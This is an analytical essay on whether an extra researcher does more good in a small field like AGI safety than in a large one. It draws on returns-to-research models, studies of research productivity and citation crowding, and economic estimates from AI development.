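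Vollmer's and Shlegeris's estimates also differ by only a factor of two, but this isn't evidence that the estimate for AGI is as reliable as the one for asteroids. Both belong to a community that people who think the risk is negligible seldom join. They also estimated different risks, one of human extinction and the other of an AI takeover.

Finally, people don't affect the average rate at which asteroids hit Earth unless they deflect one. The risk from AGI depends on what companies build, which laws governments pass and how well safety research goes. A risk estimate of 20% may assume that many more people will join the field, in which case the risk without them would be higher. Two people could agree on the risk with today's 2,000 workers and still give different estimates because one of them expects 20,000.

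## Why would one more person do more good in a small field?

People use a formula to infer from a small headcount that one more person would achieve a lot. The formula is true by definition, but it favours small fields only if progress slows in a particular way as a field grows.

### The formula

Let U be the good that a full solution to a problem would do, R the number of people working on it, and s(R) the share of the problem that R people solve. Together they do U × s(R) of good. One more person adds

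U × ds/dR,

where ds/dR is the slope of the curve, or the extra share that one extra person solves. This is the marginal value of the work. Multiplying and dividing by R leaves it unchanged:

U × ds/dR = U × [ds/(dR/R)] × (1/R).

U is importance. The term in square brackets is tractability, the extra percentage of the problem that each 1% increase in workers would solve. The last term, one divided by the number of workers, is neglectedness. For example, if 1% more workers would solve another 0.1% of a problem, its tractability is 0.1. In a field of 1,100 people, 1% is 11 people, so each of them would solve about 0.009% of the problem.

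Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University, who proposed this version, called the step "mathematically trivial" in his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, because he had only added terms that cancel out. He thought it was still worth doing, since each factor is easier to interpret and measure than the marginal value. He prefers the word "uncrowdedness" because people sometimes call an area neglected when they mean that it should get more resources, while the formula only counts the people working on it.

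In 2017, 80,000 Hours adopted a version based on doublings. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources for an easy problem might reduce the damage it does by 10–100%, but doubling them for a slow one might solve only another 1% of it.

The equation holds for any curve, so it can't show by itself that small fields are better. A smaller R makes 1/R larger, but tractability may be lower by the same factor, and then the next person achieves no more than in a large field. The headcount argument needs the additional claim that tractability doesn't change much with R. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) makes this distinction and works out what the claim implies. If tractability is a constant, k, then

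s(R) = k × ln R + a constant,

where ln is the natural logarithm. These are logarithmic returns, in which every doubling of the workforce solves the same additional share of the problem.

### A field of 1,100 and a field of 110,000

Suppose two problems are equally important and have the same returns curve, including the constant k. One has 1,100 workers, like McAleese's count of AI safety, and the other has 110,000. How much more the next person would do in the smaller field depends on the curve:

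| Progress grows with | Slope | Tractability in the larger field | Value of one more person in the smaller field |
|---|---|---|---|
| the logarithm of R | k/R | the same | 100 times as much |
| the square root of R | k/(2√R) | 10 times as high | 10 times as much |
| R | k | 100 times as high | the same |
| R to the power 1.5 | 1.5k√R | 1,000 times as high | a tenth as much |

The last row is a case of increasing returns, where each person who joins achieves more than the one before.

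If returns are logarithmic and each doubling solves 10% of the problem, k is about 0.144. The next person then solves 0.013% of the problem in the smaller field and 0.00013% in the larger one. The larger field is 6.6 doublings ahead, so it has already solved another 66% of its problem, and what remains takes far more work.

The choice of curve matters even more when the fields differ more in size. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for factory farming, a ratio of at least 3,000. If everything else is equal, the next dollar would do at least 3,000 times as much good in factory farming under logarithmic returns, and at least 55 times as much under square-root returns.

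### Why returns might be logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt gives a reason in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He imagines a problem that takes an amount of work D to solve, with no partial solution before then. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test of this, he suggests that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 person-years, should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

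Somebody this unsure can spread the probability about evenly over the tenfold ranges. If x is the least work that might be enough and y is the most, the chance of success by the time people have done z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 100 to 1 million person-years to solve, and each of the four tenfold ranges in between has a 25% chance of containing the amount of work needed. Increasing the total work from 1,000 to 10,000 person-years then raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by the same amount but takes ten times as much work. One more person-year adds about 0.011 percentage points after the first 1,000 and about 0.00011 after the first 100,000, a hundredth as much.

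Those are the chances before anyone starts. If people have done 1,000 person-years without success, D must be larger than that, and the chance that the next one succeeds rises to 0.014%. After 100,000 person-years without success, the chance is 0.00043%, because D must lie in the last tenfold range. The first chance is now 33 times the second, instead of 100 times. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on the difficulty. With that distribution, the chance is a constant divided by z, and the ratio stays at 100.

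In this model, z is all the work people have ever done on the problem, while a headcount covers only the people working on it now. Fields with the same headcount can therefore have very different values of z. A field that has had 1,100 workers for 50 years has done 55,000 person-years of work, while one that reached 1,100 workers by growing 25% a year has done about 5,500.

Headcount matters more in Cotton-Barratt's follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He points out that if one person doesn't do the work, somebody else will usually do it later, so the benefit of an extra person-year is that the solution comes sooner. The time gained is one year divided by the number of people working on the problem when it is solved. With 1,100 people, that is about eight hours, and with 110,000 it is about five minutes. If a field of 1,100 grows to 11,000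 before it succeeds, an extra person-year today brings the solution forward by only 48 minutes.

Cotton-Barratt then assumes that the field keeps growing at a steady rate and that other people's plans don't change because of the extra work. This gives a simple approximation for the value of one more unit of work:

p × B / (R × ln(y/z)).

B is the benefit of having the solution for a year, R is the current effort per year, and p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. In his nuclear fusion example, current effort is $5 billion a year, the benefit is $1,000 billion a year, and the chance of success is 50% by the time total effort has grown 100-fold. With these figures, one more dollar would bring about $22 in benefits.

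The formula again has three parts, with B as importance, 1/R as neglectedness and p/ln(y/z) as tractability. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce these factors, and he takes the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. The evidence is fairly weak, because the model gives logarithmic returns only if the probability is spread evenly over the tenfold ranges. That assumption describes what people know about a problem, not how progress in any actual field depends on the number of workers.

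In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt extends the claim to actual progress in fields with many separate problems. If the problems vary widely in difficulty, there may be about as many that take 10 to 100 person-years as take 100 to 1,000. If the harder ones are no more valuable on average, each group provides roughly the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before.

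Diminishing returns don't depend on people choosing their problems well. In a companion article, Cotton-Barratt compares researchers who always choose the best remaining problem with researchers who know nothing about the problems and work on all of them equally. Both groups get roughly logarithmic returns, though the second group's returns depart from this pattern when few problems are left. In one of his spreadsheets, with 100 problems, doubling the total work from 1,000 to 2,000 units divides the marginal value by 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would divide it by 2. With 200 problems, the same doubling divides it by 1.9.

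Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to work less well at the beginning and end of a field. He cites one study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in new ones. The study counted leading contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress. But if AGI safety is still a new field, the square-root row of the table may describe it better. In that case, the difference in size would mean that one more person does ten times as much good in AGI safety as in a field 100 times the size, rather than 100 times as much.

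### When the first people achieve little

On some problems the first people achieve very little, unlike in the diminishing-returns cases so far. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the problem was completely neglected. A commenter on a forum post by Kwa, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), points out that going from $1 million to $2 million would still have made no appreciable difference, since neither of those sums could get a vaccine to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made one. The commenter describes logarithmic returns as a starting assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, but in this case people did know something about it.

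A campaign to change a law has a similar threshold, because winning 49% of the votes usually changes nothing. More often the curve is S-shaped, with progress slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Feng argues that most real-life returns look like this and gives the spread of solar energy as an example.

The following S-shaped curve is invented. It assumes that R workers would solve R²/(R² + 110,000²) of a problem, so 110,000 workers would solve half of it.

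| Workers | Share of the problem they solve | Value of one more person (at 1,100 workers = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 11,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 110,000 | 50% | 25 |
| 1,100,000 | 99% | 0.1 |

Here a person who joins the field of 110,000 does 25 times as much good as one who joins the field of 1,100. This depends on where the curve is steep. If it took only 11,000 workers to solve half the problem, a new person would do 100 times as much good in the smaller field, the same as with logarithmic returns. If it took 1,100 workers, they would do about 250,000 times as much good there. Someone who knows that a curve is S-shaped but not where it is steep can't tell from the headcount which field to join.

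A field can start slowly partly because the first people in it have to set it up. In *A cause can be too neglected*, the forum writer saulius (2020) describes looking into the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Nobody seemed to be working on either, which saulius had thought was an advantage. But whoever starts has to build the knowledge from nothing, and probably has to found an organisation in which every employee is a beginner. A reader commented on the post that a small contribution may all go on setting up, while a large one may get past that stage.

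A commenter on Kwa's post had the same problem with adaptation to extreme heat. They had considered donating to the area but couldn't find any organisations working on it.

80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are normal and most likely logarithmic, though it accepts that some problems may have increasing returns. It expects increasing returns mostly within organisations, and perhaps at very small scales within a problem area. It is unsure about the very small scales because what the first people learn is valuable too.

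This is a reasonable answer for the founding of a field. AGI safety already has more than 100 organisations, so the next person can usually join an existing one. But set-up costs are only one cause of an S-shaped curve. If a safety method works only after several teams have each finished their part, a field of 1,100 people could still be on the slow part of the curve.

### How much can tractability differ between problems?

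Even if returns are logarithmic in every field, the constant k may be much higher in one field than in another. On 80,000 Hours' tractability scale, the highest score is 10,000 times the lowest, but Kwa argues that nearly all the problems people seriously consider differ in tractability by a factor of 100 or less.

Kwa starts with a typical problem, where doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of a solution. If a problem were ten times less tractable, it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to get the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. With 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics. If a problem were ten times more tractable than typical, a single doubling would solve it, and people rarely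 find such a problem that is also important and neglected.

This argument assumes logarithmic returns, and Kwa lists cases where that assumption fails. For example, paying people to clear a huge pile of rubbish from a garden has roughly linear returns. Other problems may have no solution, or nobody may know how to begin, and Kwa suggests both may be true of teleportation. Cotton-Barratt makes similar exceptions for perpetual motion machines, which are probably impossible, and for sending people to other stars, which would certainly take a very long time.

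The lower limit is a matter of judgement. Some of Kwa's commenters discussed a school pupil who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without success. One thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since the pupil might find a trick. Another thought it could easily be lower if the pupil had already tried everything they knew. Someone else quoted MIRI, an AI safety research institute, as saying that it didn't see a promising way to attack the core problem of AI risk. If there is no promising way, AGI safety may be one of Kwa's exceptions.

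The range also depends on how people define problems. Another commenter observes that nobody thinks of undernourishment as more than 90% solved, although fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. People tend to redefine problems so that most of the work remains, which makes tractability look more similar than it otherwise would. Redefining a problem doesn't change the marginal value of working on it, because the redefined problem is smaller and solving it does less good.

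Kwa's hundredfold range is narrow compared with the differences in importance, which cover a factor of 100 million on 80,000 Hours' scale, but it is as wide as the gap between 1,100 workers and 110,000. If the smaller field is at the bottom of Kwa's range and the larger one at the top, the two effects cancel out and one more person does the same good in either. Climate research has perhaps 20 to 95 times as many people as AGI safety, which is also within that range. So even if Kwa is right, this difference in headcount doesn't show that the next person would solve a larger share of the problem in AGI safety than in climate research.

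### Does neglectedness need its own factor?

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, call the standard definitions "perfectly sensible" but point out that they give odd results when returns are linear, meaning that every worker achieves the same amount. Tractability then doubles whenever the number of workers doubles, so the problem seems to get easier as more people join.

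They suggest splitting the slope in another way. If W₀ is all the work needed to solve the problem, the average unit of work solves a share of 1/W₀. Then

ds/dR = (1/W₀) × leverage,

where R now stands for the total work done so far, and leverage is how much the next unit of work achieves compared with the average one. With linear returns leverage is always 1. In the earlier example of a problem that might take up to 1 million person-years, the average person-year solves 0.0001% of it if we take that maximum as W₀. Leverage is then about 109 after 1,000 person-years and about 1 after 100,000.

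Leverage directly measures whether the easy opportunities are still there. MacAskill and colleagues note that it can be high even in a field where people already do a lot of work, perhaps because of a recent discovery. But calculating leverage requires W₀, and nobody knows how much work it would take to make AGI safe, whereas people can at least count the workers.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations, has a different objection. Its researchers define tractability as the share of a problem that one more unit of resources solves, which is ds/dR itself. Neglectedness is then only one of several things that affect tractability, along with political opposition, economic incentives and how many people have to cooperate. They also argue that anybody who knows all three of 80,000 Hours' factors already knows how cost-effective the work is, and so doesn't need to split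 cost-effectiveness into factors.

People can sometimes estimate cost-effectiveness without knowing how many others work on the problem or assuming anything about diminishing returns. For example, Britain's health service will pay up to about $25,000 for one extra year of healthy life, while a charity that gives out mosquito nets saves a child's life for about $7,500, by one estimate.

When no such estimate exists, the Founders Pledge researchers use neglectedness. They rank problems by importance divided by resources received, then judge whether the other influences on tractability are strong enough to change the ranking. A critic replied that anyone can make this ratio infinite by defining the problem as "helping this one poor person", if nobody has yet helped that person. The defence was that many useful measures break down in extreme cases, and that it still makes sense to use the ratio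 to compare malaria with diabetes.

People who want to keep neglectedness as a separate factor use AI safety as their example. They find it very hard to say how much good another $1,000 would do there. They would be somewhat more confident estimating how good it would be to solve the whole problem, how much of it doubling the field would solve, and how many people work on it now. A sceptic replied that the doubling question is no easier, because answering it also requires some idea of how much work a full solution would take.

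People have to guess the difficulty either way, as the sceptic says, but if returns are logarithmic, a bad guess causes a much smaller error with the separate factors. Suppose one person thinks solving a problem will take 100 times the work done so far, and another thinks a million times. In Cotton-Barratt's formula only the logarithm of that number matters, so their estimates of tractability differ by a factor of three. If they instead divided the whole problem by the work it requires, their estimates would differ by a factor of 10,000.

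## Does research slow down per person as a field grows?

In most fields where this has been measured, each researcher contributes less as the field grows. Earlier researchers may already have found the easier ideas, in which case the amount of past work matters more than the number of people working today. Or people working at the same time may repeat or delay each other's work, so that the current number of researchers matters directly. Most studies measure the two effects together, which makes it hard to say what their results imply for someone choosing a field.

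### Harder ideas and duplicated work

Ideas get harder to find because people find the easier ones first. If chemists start with the most promising compounds for a new drug, someone who joins later has to test less promising ones, even if everyone else has left by then.

Duplication depends on how many people work in the field at the same time. Two teams may test the same compound because neither knows about the other. People may also have to wait for one another's results. If a project consists of five three-month experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before, it takes 15 months however many people join.

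Economists often put both effects into one equation. The version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β),

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology improves. The exponent λ describes duplication and waiting, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as much.

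If λ is ¾, the value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, doubling a field's staff multiplies its progress by 2^0.75, or 1.68. A field where 1,000 people make 100 discoveries a year would make 168 with 2,000 people. Yearly discoveries per person would fall from 0.1 to 0.084. The next person to join would add three quarters of the average, which is 0.075 discoveries a year in the field of 1,000 and 0.063 in the field of 2,000.

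The same equation gives the advantage of joining a field of 1,100 people over one of 110,000, if the fields differ only in size:

| λ | Yearly progress after doubling the staff | Progress per person | Value of one more person in the smaller field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | the same |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 16% lower | 3 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 29% lower | 10 times as much |
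| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 41% lower | 32 times as much |
| 0 | unchanged | 50% lower | nothing in either field |

With λ at ¾, duplication makes the next person about three times as valuable in the smaller field, compared with 100 times under logarithmic returns.

The ¾ is an assumption, not a measurement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from an estimate for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, which put β at 3.1 assuming λ was 1. It then sets λ to ¾ and lowers β to 2.4. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by about 1.3% a year in both versions, because long-run growth depends only on λ divided by β. Decades of growth data therefore can't show how much of the slowdown comes from duplication.

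In this model, hiring more people speeds up progress, but the effect fades. If the number of researchers suddenly doubled and then kept growing at 4% a year, technology would at first improve by 2.1% a year instead of 1.25%. But the extra progress would make further ideas harder to find, and growth would slowly return to 1.25%. Technology would end up about 24% more advanced than without the doubling.

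### The researchers behind Moore's law

The best-known evidence that research productivity is falling comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If 100 researchers improve a product by 10% a year, and later it takes 200 to achieve the same 10%, research productivity has halved.

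Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in this field has therefore fallen by about 94%, or 6–7% a year. They also found declines across the range of industries, products and firms they studied.

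Productivity in chip research has fallen only if it is measured in percentage improvements. Each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before, so a researcher today adds many more transistors to a chip than one did in 1971. Percentages are often a sensible unit, but they may not suit safety research, where finding a way to stop a model from lying is not obviously a percentage improvement in anything.

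The chip industry fits logarithmic returns fairly well. An 18-fold increase in staff is a little over four doublings. If the staff grew steadily over about 45 years, it doubled about every 11 years, and chip density doubled about five times in each of those periods. This is only a rough check, because it uses two points in time and ignores everything else that changed between them.

### The lone genius exchange

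People who work on AI were debating this pattern years before Bloom and colleagues published their study. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety institute MIRI, wrote that "human science scales ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists". He thought the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the later period had many more scientists. He admitted that he was judging most fields from a distance.

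Yudkowsky considered whether problems get harder at about the rate at which fields hire people. He thought this might be true of the chip maker Intel but didn't think Intel was typical. As other explanations, he suggested that science may consist of long chains of steps that people have to take in order, or that new ideas may have to wait until the previous generation of scientists dies. In either case, adding scientists beyond some point would do nothing, and λ would be close to zero.

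Hallquist's *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013) is a reply to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong. Hallquist agreed that an extra decade helps research more than extra people do, and that twice as many researchers rarely solve a problem twice as fast. But he doubted the returns on adding researchers were as poor as Yudkowsky claimed. He thought Intel was fairly typical, and that harder problems explained most of the slowdown.

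Hallquist also argued that people give lone geniuses too much credit. The atomic bomb took much more physics than Einstein's, as well as the whole Manhattan Project, yet some people think Einstein invented it. Nobel Prizes are increasingly shared, and single-author scientific papers have almost disappeared. He thought this bias makes it easy to believe that a small group like MIRI could build AGI before Google or the American government.

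These examples show that big advances now take many people, but not that more people bring much more progress. If a discovery that once took one scientist now takes 50, progress per scientist has fallen, which is what Yudkowsky was trying to explain.

The data on computer chips don't settle the matter either. Chip density kept doubling while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which we would expect whether the industry needed all the extra researchers or most of them contributed nothing. Companies paid their salaries, which counts slightly in Hallquist's favour, since a company that could drop most of its research staff and lose nothing would have a strong reason to do so. But a company may also hire researchers to reach a result before its rivals, even if the result would have come just as soon without them.

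Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, replied to Hallquist with a list of questions that he expected MIRI to answer mainly by trying to do the research. One was how much of the work of making AI safe people could do in parallel. Nobody seems to have measured this since.

### What happens when a field publishes too much

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) looked for signs of crowding in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected new ideas to have trouble spreading in large fields, because readers who can't keep up will rely on papers they already know, and authors will present their work as an addition to those papers. When many new ideas arrive at once, they may also compete for attention, so that none spreads through the whole field.

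Citation patterns fit this account. Chu and Evans compared each year's list of the 50 most-cited papers in a subject with the next year's. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same, was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. A successful paper from 1980 took about nine years to join the top 0.1% in a subject with 1,000 papers a year. In the largest subjects it took less than a year, which suggests that a paper's rise no longer depended on readers gradually discovering it.

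They also gave each paper a disruption score, which is positive if later authors mostly cite the paper without its sources, as if it had replaced them, and negative if they mostly cite both. The first two percentages in each row below come from their fitted curves, and multiplying them by the number of papers gives the counts.

| Papers per year | Share with a positive score | Number | Share in the most disruptive 5% of papers | Number |
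|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields still produce a greater number of disruptive papers. A field with 100 times as many papers has about 27 times as many with a positive disruption score and about seven times as many in the top group. Square-root returns would give ten times as many, so by this measure the returns are somewhere near square-root, well above no benefit and well below full benefit.

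The smaller of the two increases may partly come from how the score is calculated. In a large field, more papers cite a paper's sources without citing the paper itself. Each of them moves the paper's score towards zero, so extreme scores are rarer. This can't turn a positive score negative, so it doesn't explain the fall from 49% to 13%.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. A field may keep citing the same papers because they are correct. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans discuss the possibility that a field's age matters rather than its size. Researchers in a small, new field may try many directions until they find a productive one, and the field may then grow as a result. Size still had an effect after Chu and Evans allowed for the passage of time, but they say they can't rule out other causes.

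*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, calls the study's hypothesis "very plausible" but makes an exception for tools that a small lab can easily test. Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, spread quickly through a large field because anyone could see that it worked. The post gives no data, but the distinction seems useful for AI safety, because researchers can soon tell whether a new method finds more faults in a model, but a theory about systems that don't exist yet could go unread for years.

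### Small teams and large fields

People sometimes cite another study by Evans as evidence that small fields do better. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams more often disrupt earlier work and large teams more often develop it.

This result is about team size, and a large field can consist of small teams. A field of 110,000 people could have 22,000 teams of five. The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?* points out that the difference already appears among teams of one to ten people. In that article, the sociologist John Walsh suggests that small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers.

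The study doesn't show that large teams are less valuable, since somebody has to develop the ideas that small teams come up with. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funding many small, largely disconnected efforts and expecting most of them to fail. A growing field can follow this advice, although disconnected teams are more likely to repeat each other's work.

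### How hard it is to move scientists

A field can grow by attracting scientists from other fields, but they don't move easily. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In some of its competitions, the NIH sets aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse.

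Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) compares applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years.

He also used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much money would persuade them to change direction. Each scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, so $100 million would produce a change of that size in only 25 scientists. A topic's similarity to their earlier work mattered much more than the money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

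The $4 million is grant money for research, not the cost to one person of changing careers. Moving into AI safety may also be easier for a machine-learning researcher than studying another disease would be for a biologist with a laboratory full of specialised equipment. But the result suggests that a small field can stay small even when funders want it to grow. It also means that someone who already has the right skills and is willing to move may be worth more than an average newcomer. Myers also found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, a benefit that may more than cover the grants' extra cost.

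### Returns to researchers and chips in AI

Recent work on AI has tried to estimate the returns directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems could keep accelerating their own development. The answer depends partly on the return to research, which the paper defines as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of the same ability.

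They assume that both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year. That makes the return about 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency in the long run. The comparable figure for the whole economy in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about 0.3, and the rough calculation for computer chips gives about 5. We can't use these figures to rank the fields by how much good a researcher does, because doubling chip density and doubling algorithmic efficiency are different achievements.

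Even with a return of 1, AI research productivity by Bloom and colleagues' definition has been falling by about two thirds a year, because achieving the same rate of improvement takes three times as much effort each year as the year before.

The estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates of efficiency growth for leading models that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, so the return could be between 0.8 and 2.1. They measure the growth in researchers by the total staff of AI companies, which may have grown faster than the research staff. They also leave out most of the research that AI systems now do. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting the research done by AI would raise the growth in effort and lower the return.

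AI research requires both people and chips, and a company that hires researchers may not have enough chips for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Zero means adding people is useless without more chips, and a high number means people can largely make up for a lack of chips.

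The answer depends on how the model measures computing. The elasticity is 2.58 when the model treats all research computing alike, which means people can replace chips quite easily. It falls to −0.10, practically zero, when the model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models. The data come from a few companies that were all expanding quickly, and the calculation assumes all researchers are equally good. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, which is hard to dispute because the two results are near opposite ends of the range.

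Another approach is to look at how companies divide their spending. If a company spends its money as efficiently as possible, the share it spends on people shows how much a 1% increase in people adds to its research effort. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses pay at American research organisations to estimate that effect at 0.8%, while a 1% increase in computing adds 0.2%. This helps explain why AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled every two. However, the two percentages add up to 1% by assumption, so doubling both people and computers must double output in the model. The model therefore can't be used to test whether research has diminishing returns overall.

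Douglas and Verstyuk's figure of 0.8 is also probably too high for the leading AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. By the same method, doubling the researchers without adding chips would then increase research effort by 26%, compared with 74% using 0.8.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives people an even smaller role. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. By a back-of-the-envelope calculation, if growth in computing power halved and hiring continued as before, progress would slow by about 45%. If growth in hiring halved too, progress would slow by 50%, so continued hiring would make up for only a tenth of the loss.

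All of these estimates are for capability work. A safety team that trains and tests large models may need nearly as many chips as a capability team, while someone who writes about policy needs almost none. Adding one person could therefore help two safety projects of the same size by quite different amounts.

### When growth makes people more productive

Colleagues can also make each other more productive. One team's software, data or proof is available to everyone who comes later, and the time it saves depends on how many people use it, so a tool that would be a waste of time in a small field can be worth building in a larger one. Suppose a testing tool takes ten person-years to build and saves each safety researcher 5% of their time. In a field of 100 people, it saves five person-years a year, so it takes two years to save as much time as it took to build. In a field of 2,000, it saves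 100 person-years a year and reaches that point in about five weeks.

Studies that rely on citations may miss many of these benefits, because a researcher who uses a common tool or hears an idea from a colleague may not cite either. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly-Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) examined US Department of Energy research grants to small firms and found that tracking only citations would miss about half of the benefits to other inventors.

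Still, better tools and more colleagues didn't prevent the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. Chip researchers today have far better computers than their predecessors had in 1971, and the measured decline already includes whatever help researchers got from tools and from each other. It doesn't rule out a period early in a field's life when that help grows faster than the difficulty.

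### From old fields to a young one

AGI safety is much younger than most of the fields in these studies, so its researchers may still be finding the easier ideas. Its subject also changes unusually fast. A new kind of model can create problems nobody has worked on, which gives newcomers more easy ideas to find, but it can also make earlier results useless. The chip industry had a much more stable goal, so its record is probably a poor guide to how quickly safety ideas will run out.

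How crowded AGI safety is depends on where you draw the field's boundary. The count of 1,282 safety papers at ten conferences in 2025 puts it near the small end of Chu and Evans's range, where about half of papers are disruptive. But the same conferences also publish the rest of machine learning, and three of them alone accepted more than 12,000 papers that year. A safety paper competes with all of them for reviewers and readers, so safety researchers work in a very large field unless they mostly read each other's papers.

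Duplication may be less of a problem in a field of 2,000 people, who can more easily find out what the others are doing. If the field doubled to 4,000 and λ were between ½ and ¾, an additional person would add 16–29% less per year than one would today. Under logarithmic returns, they would add 50% less. None of the studies measured λ for AI safety, and it could be well below ½ because some tasks can't start until others are finished.

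## Could a problem have few workers for good reasons?

A problem may have few workers partly because some people considered it and decided they couldn't achieve much there. In that case, the small headcount is partly evidence against the problem. The strength of this evidence depends on what those people knew and whether they shared your goals. Calculations of diminishing returns leave it out because they treat the size of a field as accidental.

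### If other people choose well

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that the next person in a field of R workers does V/R of good, where V combines importance and tractability. You can see only some of what determines V. Call your estimate a, and call the part you can't see e:

value of the next person = (a + e) / R.

If other people pick problems at random, R is unrelated to e, which averages zero. The next person's expected value is then a/R, so for the same a, joining a field a tenth of the size is worth ten times as much.

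Now suppose everybody else shares your values and also knows e. People then move to problems where one more person would do more good, which lowers the value of joining those fields and raises the value of joining the ones they left. They stop moving when the next person would do the same amount of good in every field that has workers. Small fields are then small because a + e is small, so a field's size doesn't help you choose among them. Problems with no workers are the worst ones to join, because even the first person would do less good there than elsewhere.

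For example, suppose problem A has 1,000 workers, problem B has 10,000, and you think V is 100,000 units of good for each. If the headcounts came about at random, the next person does 100 units of good on A and 10 on B. If other people chose well, V must be ten times as large for B as for A, so at least one of your estimates is wrong. If the true values are 20,000 for A and 200,000 for B, the next person does 20 units of good on either problem.

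You probably don't know which of these worlds you live in, so you have to average them:

| Chance that other people chose well | Next person in A | Next person in B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| 10% | 92 | 11 | 8.4 times |
| 50% | 60 | 15 | 4 times |
| 90% | 28 | 19 | 1.5 times |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | none |

The figure of 20 units is invented, and a different one would change the three middle rows.

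Headcount can be misleading even when you compare problems that look equally important and tractable, as A and B did in the example. Defenders of the headcount argument can reply that nobody ranks problems by headcount alone, and that this comparison already allows for the merits of the larger field. But you can adjust only for differences you can see, so the defence fails unless you know at least as much about both problems as the people who chose between them.

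### If other people want different things

A field can also be small because other people care less about its results than you do, which doesn't make the work less useful by your standards. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) estimates how much more value you can get from working in such a field. In its model, society spends money on many things until the last dollar spent on each buys equal value, as society judges it. Someone who cares about one of those things K times as much as society does should then get K times as much value from spending on it. For example, a person who cares ten times as much as average about animal suffering should expect about ten times the usual return from working to reduce it.

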